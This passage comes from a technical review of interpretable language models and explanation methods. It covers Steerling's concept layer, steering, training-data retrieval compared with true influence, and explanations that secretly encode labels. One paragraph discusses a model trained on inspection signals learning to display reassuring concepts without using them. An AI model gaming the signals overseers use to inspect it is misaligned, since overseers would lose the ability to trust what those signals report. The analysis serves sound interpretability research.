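| Independence loss | lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The concept loss is hard to interpret because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk. Atlas assigned about eight labels per chunk in its final evaluation. If the reported loss is an average over all the concepts, a network that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would score about 0.0023. In February, Guide Labs reported a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in text held back from training. This still measures agreement with labels from the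 automated pipeline rather than from people.

On seven benchmarks, Steerling outperformed two older models of similar size and trailed four others. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics:

| Model | Average of seven | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 48.2% | 17.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 65.4% | 48.7% |
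| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 64.3% | 46.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 63.7% | 67.5% |

Steerling is about 6 points below the average of the other six and 16 points below the best. Guide Labs points out that these models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That probably explains much of the gap, but the comparison can't separate the effect of less training from that of the concept layer. LLaDA, which also fills in masked tokens, is 10 points ahead of Steerling.

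### What went wrong in training

The main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens. Halfway through, Steerling's MMLU score began to fall, eventually dropping about a quarter below its peak. Guide Labs traced this to a schedule that masked more and more of the text, until the model had too little context to learn from. The training data also contained too little mathematics and code.

The independence loss stayed near zero for the first two thirds of the run and then rose sharply, which means the named and unnamed parts had begun to carry overlapping information. By then, training relied less on the correct labels and masked most of the text. Concept contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85 during the run, so a higher score on that metric didn't mean the concepts were more clearly separated.

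Guide Labs tried to correct these problems in a second run of 150 billion tokens, known as mid-training. This run used more mathematics and code, masked text more evenly, and applied the independence loss to the residual as well as the unnamed concepts. MMLU rose from 29.8% to 46.4% and GSM8K from 14.0% to 44.4%. Concept contribution rose from 0.851 to 0.876. The independence loss fell from 1.907 to 1.546, so entanglement decreased but remained well above its level early in the main run.

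### Steering compared with prompting

If the concepts work as their names suggest, strengthening one should make the model write about it. Guide Labs calls this steering. The method in its main tests does not edit the concept scores. It adds the concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers of the encoder:

h ← h + γ K_c / ‖K_c‖

The constant γ sets the strength of the alteration. The later encoder layers then process the altered vector in ways that the exact formula for the logits doesn't describe. This kind of test measures whether the concept vectors are useful for control, but not whether the agreement condition holds.

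Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested 100 concepts on 2,000 text samples, with Mistral as the judge. One score, from 0 to 2, measured how strongly the concept appeared in the text, and another measured the quality of the writing. The harmonic mean of the two is low if either is low:

2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

Steering scored 0.997, compared with 0.029 without it, but Nguyen didn't compare steering with simply asking for the concept. In June, Guide Labs made this comparison on 72 concepts by adding the concept's name and description to the prompt:

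| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before mid-training, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before mid-training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering produced more of the requested concept than prompting did, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly Guide Labs injected them. Guide Labs concluded that the model couldn't handle injected vectors because training had never included any.

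Mid-training therefore included four short phases with injected vectors, for which Guide Labs labelled individual tokens instead of whole chunks. One loss trained the concept layer to recognise the injected concept, and another raised the probability of words that are unusually common in text about it. In a trial run of 10 billion tokens, steering scored 1.189 with these phases and 1.088 without them. In the full run it scored only 1.148, just below the 1.156 for prompting. The comparison with prompting probably favours steering, because the prompting score comes from the weaker model before mid-training.

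Guide Labs has also used the concepts to prevent harmful replies. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that concept control reduced the rate of harmful outputs from 80% to 29% on prompts about subjects such as weapons and self-harm. One method suppresses concepts that are active during a harmful reply. Another copies the whole pattern of concept scores from the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes it on the model. The second method can produce a refusal even if the concepts have misleading names. The published results don't show how often concept control would make the model refuse harmless requests. Guide Labs says it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

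### An independent test on medical cases

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing Steerling's concepts could correct dangerous mistakes. They gave the model descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent attention. Among the descriptions written by a doctor, Steerling recognised 47 of the 132 hazards.

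They then changed the scores of 20 concepts for each case. They chose concepts that behaved differently in recognised and missed hazards, without regard to their names. In a control test, they set randomly chosen concepts to zero:

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard-related concepts set to high but normal values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
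| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The edits did more harm than good, and the hazard-related concepts worked no better than random ones. Strangely, switching off the hazard-related concepts worked better than any other fixed setting for them.

Chance may explain much of this. Steerling recognised 36% of the hazards before any edit. If it had answered every case again with a 36% chance of being right each time, it would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 correct answers, close to the result for random concepts. The original answers were randomly sampled, so a second run without edits would show how many change by chance. Basu and colleagues also judged whether the model had recognised a hazard by searching its reply for keywords, which can miss unusual wording.

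The choice of task may also have put Steerling at a disadvantage. Basu and colleagues describe its concept library as medical, but Guide Labs classifies only about 8% of the concepts under medicine. The experiment is still important evidence against the claim that a visible concept gives users a reliable way to correct an error. Editing worked better in Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with no built-in concept layer. Basu and colleagues added a direction they had calculated after training, which corrected 19 of 79 misses but made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong.

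The June report doesn't discuss this experiment. One possible reply, based on its account of the steering problems, is that concepts become useful controls only after a model has trained with edits to them.

Since the model's first release, Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, have announced an invitation-only platform that uses a version of Steerling trained to follow instructions. An August version of the Guide Labs report adds a section on this further training. The February code release omits the training code, so outsiders can run the model and test its concepts but can't easily repeat the training with different losses.

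### Does training on labels only make the model look interpretable?

Shortly after Guide Labs released Steerling, a forum user compared its concept loss to the "Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. Such training can teach the model to produce reassuring signals without changing how it works. The concern is that Steerling could learn to display the right concepts without using them to make decisions.

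The concept loss would allow Steerling to learn to detect "Risk and Danger" perfectly while giving the concept a vector that hardly affects any word. The unnamed concepts and the residual would then produce the advice about savings. But the concept's relevance score would be close to zero, because it depends on the concept's effect on the logit. A list of the five highest scores could still look convincing, which is another reason to report the total share of the named concepts.

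Guide Labs's general answer to this kind of objection is that, without labels, nothing in training makes a network organise itself around concepts that people recognise. Guide Labs acknowledges that the decomposition could be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if most of the prediction came from the residual, and it designed several of the losses to prevent this. But these losses reduce the residual mainly by training the unnamed concepts to take its place, so they don't ensure that the named concepts contribute much to the prediction.

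### Are concepts directions?

Steerling represents each concept as a direction, so adding more of a concept's vector should strengthen that concept. Many researchers think ordinary language models already work this way, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Guide Labs argues that its architecture guarantees this property rather than leaving it to emerge on its own.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) presents two experiments against treating the hypothesis as a general rule. In the first, Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length. Lengthening the vector switched the model to another behaviour instead of strengthening the same one. In the second, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

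Hewitt grants that adding vectors often works well for steering, and that simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from a model's internal vectors. Critics could object that Hewitt searched for vectors with these strange effects, so they may not resemble the concepts a model uses naturally. Hewitt replies that the vectors researchers usually use, such as differences between average internal states, are not clearly more natural, and invites critics to define the distinction precisely.

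The experiments used what Hewitt calls "common LLMs", so they don't directly test a network with a built-in concept layer. Steerling's output head is guaranteed to be linear, so doubling a concept's score doubles its contribution to every logit. Hewitt's warning applies more to the encoder, where Steerling's steering method adds its vectors. The encoder's layers don't have to treat a vector twice as long as twice as much of the concept, or the sum of two vectors as both concepts together. Before mid-training, some concepts never became active however strongly Guide Labs injected them, which suggests that a fixed direction at the output doesn't guarantee a predictable response in the encoder.

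## Similar training examples and influential training examples

Steerling's explanations also include training data. For the reply about putting all one's savings into one stock, Guide Labs shows three training passages, each with a similarity score of 0.96. One of them begins, "Expect what is reasonable and you'll take reasonable risks along the way". When Guide Labs released the model, it announced that Steerling could trace any token it generates to its training data. A similarity score can't show that the model gave this advice because it had learned it from these passages, though a reader could easily conclude that. Such a conclusion is a claim about what the model would have written without them.

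### What influence means

To find the influence of a training example z on the prediction for an input x, train the network once on all the data and once without z, then compare the two predictions:

influence of z on x = f(x, trained on everything) − f(x, trained without z)

The influence is positive if z raised the score and negative if z lowered it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls the effect of removal the gold-standard definition, but notes that computing it exactly is infeasible because every example needs its own training run. Even two networks trained on the same data usually differ, because training starts from random parameters and processes the data in random order. A fair comparison of networks trained with and without z must therefore fix these random choices or average over many runs.

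Influence and similarity can diverge widely, as in a small invented model that scores a film review by adding up one weight for each word. All the weights start at zero, and training adjusts them in small steps until the model reproduces every rating exactly. The training set contains ten copies of the review "charming, funny, clever, warm", rated +2, and one review consisting only of the word "schmaltzy", rated −3. Training gives each word of praise a weight of 0.5 and "schmaltzy" a weight of −3. A new review containing all five words therefore scores 4 × 0.5 − 3 = −1.

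| Removed before retraining | Cosine similarity to the new review | New score | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the praise | 0.89 | −1 | 0 |
| The "schmaltzy" review | 0.45 | 2 | −3 |
| All ten copies of the praise | 0.89 | −3 | 2 |

The most similar example has no influence, because training on the nine remaining identical copies gives the same weights. The less similar example determines whether the score is positive or negative. Each of the ten copies has an influence of zero, but together they have an influence of 2, so adding up individual influences can give the wrong answer for a group.

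Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found a similar mismatch with real images. They trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the training 7s made the model less likely to label a new 7 correctly. One had this effect because the model treated it as very different from the new 7. A basic similarity measure, the product of the pixels, suggests instead that every training 7 helps, because pixel values are never negative.

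*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a study of text classifiers, uses the same distinction. It gives a positive score to training examples whose removal should lower the model's confidence and a negative score to those whose removal should raise it. A list of nearest neighbours doesn't include this information.

### Estimating influence without retraining

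*Concept Influence* (2026) describes leave-one-out retraining as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation even for small models. Researchers usually estimate its result instead. An influence function does this by treating removal as a gradual change. Each training example starts with a weight of 1 in the training loss, and removing it means reducing that weight to 0. The influence function measures how fast the prediction changes as the weight moves slightly away from 1. Researchers then estimate the effect of removal by assuming that the prediction keeps changing at this rate until the weight reaches 0.

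For a network trained on n examples, the predicted rise in the loss on x after removing z is

ΔL(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how training on z changes the parameters. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set, and it measures how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The gradient ∇L(x) describes how the loss on the new input x changes with the parameters.

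The last part of the formula, (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z), predicts how the parameters change when z is removed. For example, a model with one parameter θ that learns the average of 1, 2, 3 and 6 by minimising ½(θ − y)² reaches θ = 3. There, H is 1 and the gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will change θ by −3/4, to 2.25. The exact result is 2, the average of the other numbers. The estimate would be closer in a larger dataset, where each example has less weight.

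The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks generally violate both conditions. So does the film model, because many sets of word weights reproduce the ratings exactly. Once the fit is exact, every training gradient is zero, and the formula gives every review an influence of zero. It misses the effect of the "schmaltzy" review because even a tiny weight on that review eventually leads to the same fit, and the score jumps from −1 to 2 only when the review's weight is exactly 0.

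Computing and inverting H for a network with p parameters and n training examples takes about np² + p³ operations, which is too many when p is in the millions. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of H⁻¹ and ∇L(x) in many small steps, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They then compare the result with the gradient of every training example. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of retraining for the 500 images with the largest estimated influence. They also tested a convolutional network, but resumed training from the finished parameters, which is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

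TracIn, a second method, follows the training process. A training step on z changes the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size, and so lowers the loss on x by about η∇L(x)·∇L(z). TracIn adds up this product over several saved stages t of training:

Σ_t η_t ∇L_t(x)·∇L_t(z)

It needs gradients for the training examples at each stage, but *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that it doesn't need the Hessian. The sum measures what each example contributed to the training steps, which isn't the same as the effect of leaving that example out. In the film model, every copy of the praise would get credit for the weights it helped to set, although removing any one copy would change nothing.

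Representer points are cheaper still, but they cover only the output head. Suppose that training adds a penalty λ‖w‖² on the head's weights w and continues until the gradient is zero. Solving for w shows that each logit v(x) is a sum over the training examples:

v(x) = Σ_i α_i h_i·h(x), where α_i = −(1/(2λn)) ∂L_i/∂v_i

Here h_i is the encoder's vector for training example i and L_i is its loss. Each term multiplies a similarity, h_i·h(x), by a factor that is close to zero if the network already fits the example well, so even a near neighbour can contribute almost nothing. The method needs only one stored vector and one derivative per example. The sum is exact for the trained network, but it doesn't predict the effect of retraining without one of the examples, because removing it would change the other factors and the encoder that produced every vector.

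### Checking the estimates against retraining

To test influence estimates, researchers usually remove many examples at once. They choose a random subset of the training data, add up the estimated effects of its members, retrain the model without them and record the actual change. They repeat this for many subsets, then calculate the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

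Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, showed how poorly the older methods did on this test and how much better an exact calculation can do. They removed random subsets of 1% of the data:

| Network | Best older methods | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained to classify small photographs | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2B, a language model, trained to follow instructions | no better than chance | 0.97 |

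MAGIC calculates the exact rate of change by working backwards through every step of the training run. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the result describes one network rather than the average over possible runs. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the examples' weights, which many standard procedures don't do without adjustment. Removing a random 1% of the examples leaves most copies of a repeated fact in place, so a high score doesn't show that MAGIC could predict the effect of removing every document that teaches one fact.

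The main obstacle is that MAGIC needs about as much computation as the original training run for every prediction it explains. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* by measuring combinations of predictions in a single pass and estimating the individual influences from a limited number of passes. With the same amount of computation, their methods beat the available alternatives on a ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters, but Steerling has almost 90 times as many parameters as that language model.

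Influence estimates are less reliable for large groups of examples and large models. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) notes that removing a group can move the parameters too far for the standard formula to hold, and adds a correction that improves the estimates for linear models. For large language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

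Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how repetition affects the estimates. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from their documents, so they could check how many of the right documents each method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, TRAK, a fast approximation of influence functions, found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 per fact, it found fewer than 10%. EK-FAC, a more careful approximation, fell from 70% to 45%.

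Part of this drop may follow from the definition of influence. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them probably changes very little, so each should get a low score. But the methods also ranked unrelated documents higher, which the definition doesn't justify. Yu and colleagues trace this partly to the standard loss, whose gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Once the model has learned a fact, p is close to 1 and the gradient almost vanishes, as it does in the film model. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a different dataset, removing the factor also improved results by up to 4.9 times in a test that actually retrained the model.

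The experiment included two methods that don't use gradients. Comparing the model's final internal vectors worked poorly in every setting, which is a reason to doubt any explanation based on such similarities. BM25, a standard search formula that matches words, worked well throughout, but the invented functions had unique names, which made them easy to match.

### When training examples vote

Some networks give training examples a direct part in the prediction. In a deep weighted averaging classifier, which Card, Zhang and Smith (2018), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, introduced, the training examples vote on the label. The encoder produces a vector h for the new input, and each stored example i has a vote that shrinks with its distance:

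w_i = exp(−‖h − h_i‖²)

P(k) = Σ_{i with label k} w_i / Σ_i w_i

Suppose there are only three training examples. Two positive ones lie at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.5, and a negative one lies at 1. Their votes are 0.905, 0.607 and 0.368, so the probability of "positive" is 1.512 / 1.880, or 80%. Without the closest example's vote, it would be 62%.

The design has little effect on accuracy. On eight of nine datasets of tables, images and text, it came within 0.3 percentage points of an ordinary network, and on the ninth it was 1.4 points worse. Each pass through the training data took about 50% longer. The complete explanation lists every training example, which is too many for anyone to read, but the five closest alone gave the same label as the full vote for 77% to 99% of inputs, depending on the dataset. Small votes can also show that an input is unfamiliar. Card and colleagues show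 a photograph of wide-legged trousers, a rare style in the training data, for which even the closest examples had small votes. The network labelled it correctly, but the small votes are a reason not to rely on the label.

An example's vote differs from its influence, because every example also helped train the encoder. Deleting an example from the stored list removes its vote and leaves the other distances unchanged, but retraining without it can change them all. An example too far away to have a noticeable vote may have helped train the encoder to separate schmaltzy films from charming ones. The example with the largest vote may have hardly any influence if the data contain near-copies of it. Card and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to explain why the network weights the examples as it does.

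The same applies to the source photographs of ProtoPNet's prototypes and to SelfExplain's "influential concepts". Only retraining without them would show whether they were influential.

### PRISM's prototypes and their training passages

PRISM is the prototype language model in *Prototype Language Models*. An earlier announcement, *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025), explains how the model links its predictions to training data. For each prototype, the developers store a list of the training tokens whose vectors lie closest to it, together with the surrounding text. When the model predicts a word, the software weights these lists by how active each prototype is. If only two prototypes are active, with activities of 0.6 and 0.2, the passages for the first receive three quarters of the total weight.

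This takes no more computation than generating the word, but the weights measure only similarity. The current text and the stored passages both resemble the prototype. Unlike ProtoPNet, PRISM doesn't replace each prototype with a training example, so a prototype is the centre of a cluster and may not match any single passage. Part of the prediction can also come from a residual that has no passages attached. Ley and Adebayo present PRISM as a way to identify which training samples a model relies on, but the method can't show that.

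The 2026 paper also estimates influence by applying the influence formula to the prototype vectors alone and treating the rest of the network as fixed. In this estimate, a training token affects a prediction mainly through prototypes that both use. Storing a short record for each training token made the calculation 470 times faster than EK-FAC on the same hardware, in a model with 124 million parameters. Within PRISM, a simplified version of the score kept about 80% of the training sequences that the full version ranked in the top 5%.

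*Prototype Language Models* also finds substantial overlap between PRISM's rankings and EK-FAC's, but uses EK-FAC's as a reference, "not as ground truth". This caution is justified, since EK-FAC did poorly in the retraining tests. PRISM's estimate also leaves out a training example's effect on the encoder, which may be most of its total effect.

### How Steerling retrieves training text

Guide Labs uses a simpler method for Steerling, because influence functions are intractable for a model and dataset of this size. Its system searches for training text that resembles the reply:

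1. The smaller model that labelled the 11 billion chunks of training text also turned each one into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
2. Guide Labs compressed each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64 and grouped the vectors into clusters. The resulting index takes up 808 GB. Uncompressed, the vectors would need about 45 terabytes.
3. When Steerling has written a reply, the system splits it into chunks and runs each one through Steerling again. It averages the internal vectors of all the tokens in a chunk into one vector of 4,096 numbers.
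4. A small network with about 15 million parameters converts this vector into 1,024 numbers, so that the system can compare it with the index.
5. The system searches the closest clusters and returns the most similar chunks, with their sources and similarity scores.

The conversion in the fourth step is necessary because the index comes from a different encoder, whose vectors Steerling's can't be compared with directly. Training adjusts the conversion network to minimise

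1 − cos(ê, e*)

where ê is its output for a chunk and e* is the vector that the smaller model gives to the same chunk. If the conversion were perfect, the search would return exactly what the smaller model alone would have found from the text of the reply. Steerling's internal vectors would add nothing. The system also needs only finished text. If a person typed the same paragraph, the system could retrieve the same passages for it, although Steerling hadn't written it.

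Guide Labs writes that retrieval is meaningful if the scores reflect the model's representation, and that they are guaranteed to do so when the search uses the same encoder as the prediction. Steerling's search uses two encoders and a learned conversion between them, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

The description of the index gives only one accuracy figure, a recall@10 of 96.8%. Guide Labs searched for 1,000 chunks already in the index, and this is the share that appeared among the first ten results of their own search. The result shows that compression rarely prevents the search from finding an exact match. It doesn't test the conversion from Steerling's vectors, because the queries were already in the index's format, and it doesn't measure whether a retrieved passage affected the model.

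Guide Labs states this limit under the heading "Similarity not causation", and elsewhere calls retrieval "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". It is less careful in its announcements. *Alignment Without Retraining* describes tracing harmful replies directly to their "training sources", although the method is the same similarity search. The claim that retrieval is a proxy for influence also needs evidence, since similarity and influence can differ as much as they do in the film model.

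Outsiders can't easily collect that evidence. Guide Labs' public software package, *Steerling*, "doesn't directly support training data attribution", according to its documentation in April 2026. Guide Labs had not announced a release of this function in any blog post title up to 29 October 2026. The platform that Plant and Guo announced does offer tracing to training data, but it is invitation-only.

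### Uses of retrieval and a test for influence

Similarity search is still useful for questions about the text itself. A retrieved passage can lead users to a source for checking a model's factual claim. If a reply is nearly identical to a training document, the search can reveal possible copying. Developers can look for harmful training data by searching for passages that resemble a harmful reply, and for labelling errors by searching for near-identical examples with different labels. These uses don't require the retrieved text to have caused the output, but developers who delete it can't assume that the behaviour will disappear.

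Showing influence would require retraining. For SelfExplain, this would take fairly little computation, because its datasets of film reviews are small. For a set of predictions, researchers could delete the training sentences that contain the retrieved phrases, retrain the classifier from scratch, and measure how much each prediction changes. They would compare this with the change after deleting the same number of random sentences, and repeat both tests with several random starting points. A second comparison would delete sentences that BM25 ranks as similar, to check whether the network's own vectors identify influential examples better than word matching does. If deleting the retrieved sentences changed the predictions much more than either alternative, it would be justified to call those sentences influential as a group.

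Steerling is too expensive to retrain for this purpose, and deleting three passages from 11 billion chunks would almost certainly have no measurable effect on ordinary financial advice. A test would have to remove whole groups of similar passages. Guide Labs has already trained smaller models with the same concept layer and could run the test on one of those. It could also fine-tune Steerling on invented facts, as Yu and colleagues did with Qwen, and check whether the search finds the training documents that contain them.

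## The opaque encoder beneath the concept layer

A user of a concept bottleneck model can see how the score for the concept "red wing" affected the predicted species, but not how the encoder, an ordinary deep network, computed that score from the pixels. Even knowing exactly which photographs the network learned the concept from would not show which features of a new photograph determine its score.

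Suppose nearly all the red-winged birds in a training set are standing among reeds, and few of the other birds are. An encoder that responds to reeds will then score "red wing" accurately on both the training photographs and test photographs from the same source. The display might show a score of 0.95 and a contribution of 2.85 to the logit for "red-winged blackbird". The arithmetic is correct, but a brown sparrow among reeds would get the same score. This differs from leakage, in which a concept's score carries extra information, because the score here measures reeds instead of red wings.

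In practice, concept bottlenecks seem to depend partly on image backgrounds, as Koh and colleagues found when they changed the backgrounds behind the birds. Ji and colleagues classify interpretable modules and treat image encoders as separate from them. They note that many self-explaining image networks calculate relevance for a few internal feature maps and then only approximate the relevance of each pixel, which is how ProtoPNet came to misplace its boxes.

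### Testing where concept detectors look

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained concept bottleneck models on the same bird photographs and knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, gradually turns a baseline image into the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the three methods they tried marked the leg.

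Independently trained networks had the same problem, so joint training can't be the only cause. However, the evidence is example pictures, and saliency maps are post-hoc explanations that may be wrong. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

A more direct test changes the photograph and runs the encoder again. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out the part of the image that a concept describes and measured how much the concept's score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then blacked out parts that belong to other concepts. A detector for tail colour should react strongly when the tail disappears and hardly at all when the beak does. They tested birds and everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects such as bowls:

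| Images | Network | Change with its own part hidden | Change with another part hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Scenes | Standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Scenes | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Scenes | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

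ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. On bird images, which part was missing made almost no difference to any of these networks. In one example, the standard bottleneck still predicted the tail colour when the tail was missing, presumably from the head and body.

The bird labels encourage this. Every bird of a species has the same attribute labels, so an encoder that recognises a crow by its head can report a black tail without looking at the tail. Raman and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Suppose a network already knows some concepts perfectly, and s of their possible values each predict another concept with an error of at most α. If each of these clues appears in at least a share β of the images, a detector can predict the other concept from the clues alone with an error of at most

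α + (1 − β)^s

If the clues occur independently, the second term is the chance that an image contains none of them. With six clues that each appear in half the images and have an error of 2%, the limit is 0.02 + 0.016, or about 3.6%. High concept accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a detector uses the right part of the image, at least when concepts tend to occur together.

Raman and colleagues also removed these correlations by generating pictures with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent, so the rest of the picture gave no clue to any one of them. All the networks learned the concepts perfectly. But a search that could change anything outside a concept's own position moved the average score by at least 0.4 in every network, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Deeper networks did worse than shallower ones even with the same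 number of parameters or the same receptive field.

This search could make the rest of the picture look like nothing in the training data. Hiding shapes was a milder test, and the seven-layer bottleneck did better on it. A concept's score changed by 0.500 when its own shape was hidden and by 0.052 when another shape was. The search changed scores less in the concept embedding model, by 0.724 instead of 1.000, but that model did far worse with hidden shapes, where the corresponding changes were 0.380 and 0.355. Raman and colleagues suggest that newer designs like this one could help with locality, but the hidden-shape results don't support that.

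Training on more varied combinations of concepts did seem to help. Raman and colleagues measured the largest difference in a concept's score between images that share its true value. With half the available combinations in the training data, this difference fell to 0.06 on the shapes and 0.14 on the real photographs. But two images can also differ in the relevant part, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the surroundings.

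### How an explanation can encode the answer

A network could avoid the problem of misread concepts by showing a piece of the input itself. For example, a film review classifier could have a selector that processes the whole review and picks one word, and a predictor that receives only that word and chooses the label. The word then seems certain to be the reason for the label.

But suppose every review contains the words "the" and "film". The selector could show "film" whenever it judges a review positive and "the" whenever it judges it negative:

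| Review | Word shown | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "The film is a warm, funny surprise" | film | positive |
| "The film is a long, dull mess" | the | negative |

The predictor soon learns which label each selected word signals. Swapping the word would then flip the label, but the selector has already determined that label from words the user never sees. The phrases SelfExplain retrieves may reveal its prediction in a similar way.

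*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that popular explanation methods can learn to encode the label in their choice of input features. L2X and INVASE train a selector and a predictor together to find the important parts of an input. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while showing its predictor a single pixel, because the pixel's position identified the digit. The paper also proves that the best solution shows at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input features as labels, and training penalises each extra feature.

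To detect the code, they introduced EVAL-X, a separate classifier that learns from images with randomly chosen pixels hidden. Because the choice is random, it contains no information about the digit, and the classifier can learn only from the values of the visible pixels. It then receives the pixels that the selector chose:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
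| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's pixel is nearly worthless, since guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' proposed remedy, also trains its predictor on random selections, so the predictor never learns a code from the selector. When the task was to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists judged which selections contained enough information for a diagnosis, and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 among four methods.

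### Codes that are harder to detect

An explanation can also show something relevant and still hide part of the reason for a prediction. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of this problem, which it calls encoding. An explanation encodes if the choice of which inputs to show gives information about the label beyond what the values of those inputs give.

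In one example, the input consists of two coins, a and b, and a switch. With the switch on, the label matches coin a 90% of the time. With the switch off, it matches coin b 90% of the time. The explanation shows the coin that matters but never the switch. Someone who knew only that coin a shows heads would expect the label "heads" with a probability of 70%, the average of 90% with the switch on and 50% with it off. Someone who also knew the selector's rule could infer from the choice of coin a that the switch was on, and this information about the hidden switch would raise the probability to 90%.

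In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's death. An explanation that shows only the scan omits the blood test that made the scan relevant.

Common checks miss such codes. Rajagopal and colleagues' sufficiency test for SelfExplain misses them because its second classifier can learn the code too. Puli and colleagues prove that two established procedures, ROAR and FRESH, can give the coin explanation their best possible score. In the versions they analyse, both procedures test whether the inputs left out of the explanation still predict the label. When the switch is on and coin a is hidden, neither coin b nor the switch predicts the label.

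EVAL-X does better, because it never gives its highest possible score to an explanation that encodes. But it can still rank an explanation that encodes above one that doesn't. If an explanation may show only one input, EVAL-X scores the coin explanation higher than one that always shows the switch, although the latter encodes nothing.

People can also exploit EVAL-X deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that looks up a classifier's predicted label and picks words from the review that are statistically associated with it. In the paper's tests, ten such words reached 83.7% accuracy on film reviews under EVAL-X, although the method used nothing from the classifier except its predicted label. If a review says that the writer's day was terrible and the film was not great, showing "terrible" would predict the negative label well, even though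 the word doesn't describe the film.

Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, uses a measure of how much information the selector's choice adds to the shown values. They prove that it ranks every honest explanation above every encoding one, and used it to find encoding in a language model's explanations of film reviews. In practice, researchers have to estimate this measure from data, as they do for leakage.

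### Graph networks whose explanations are unrelated to their reasons

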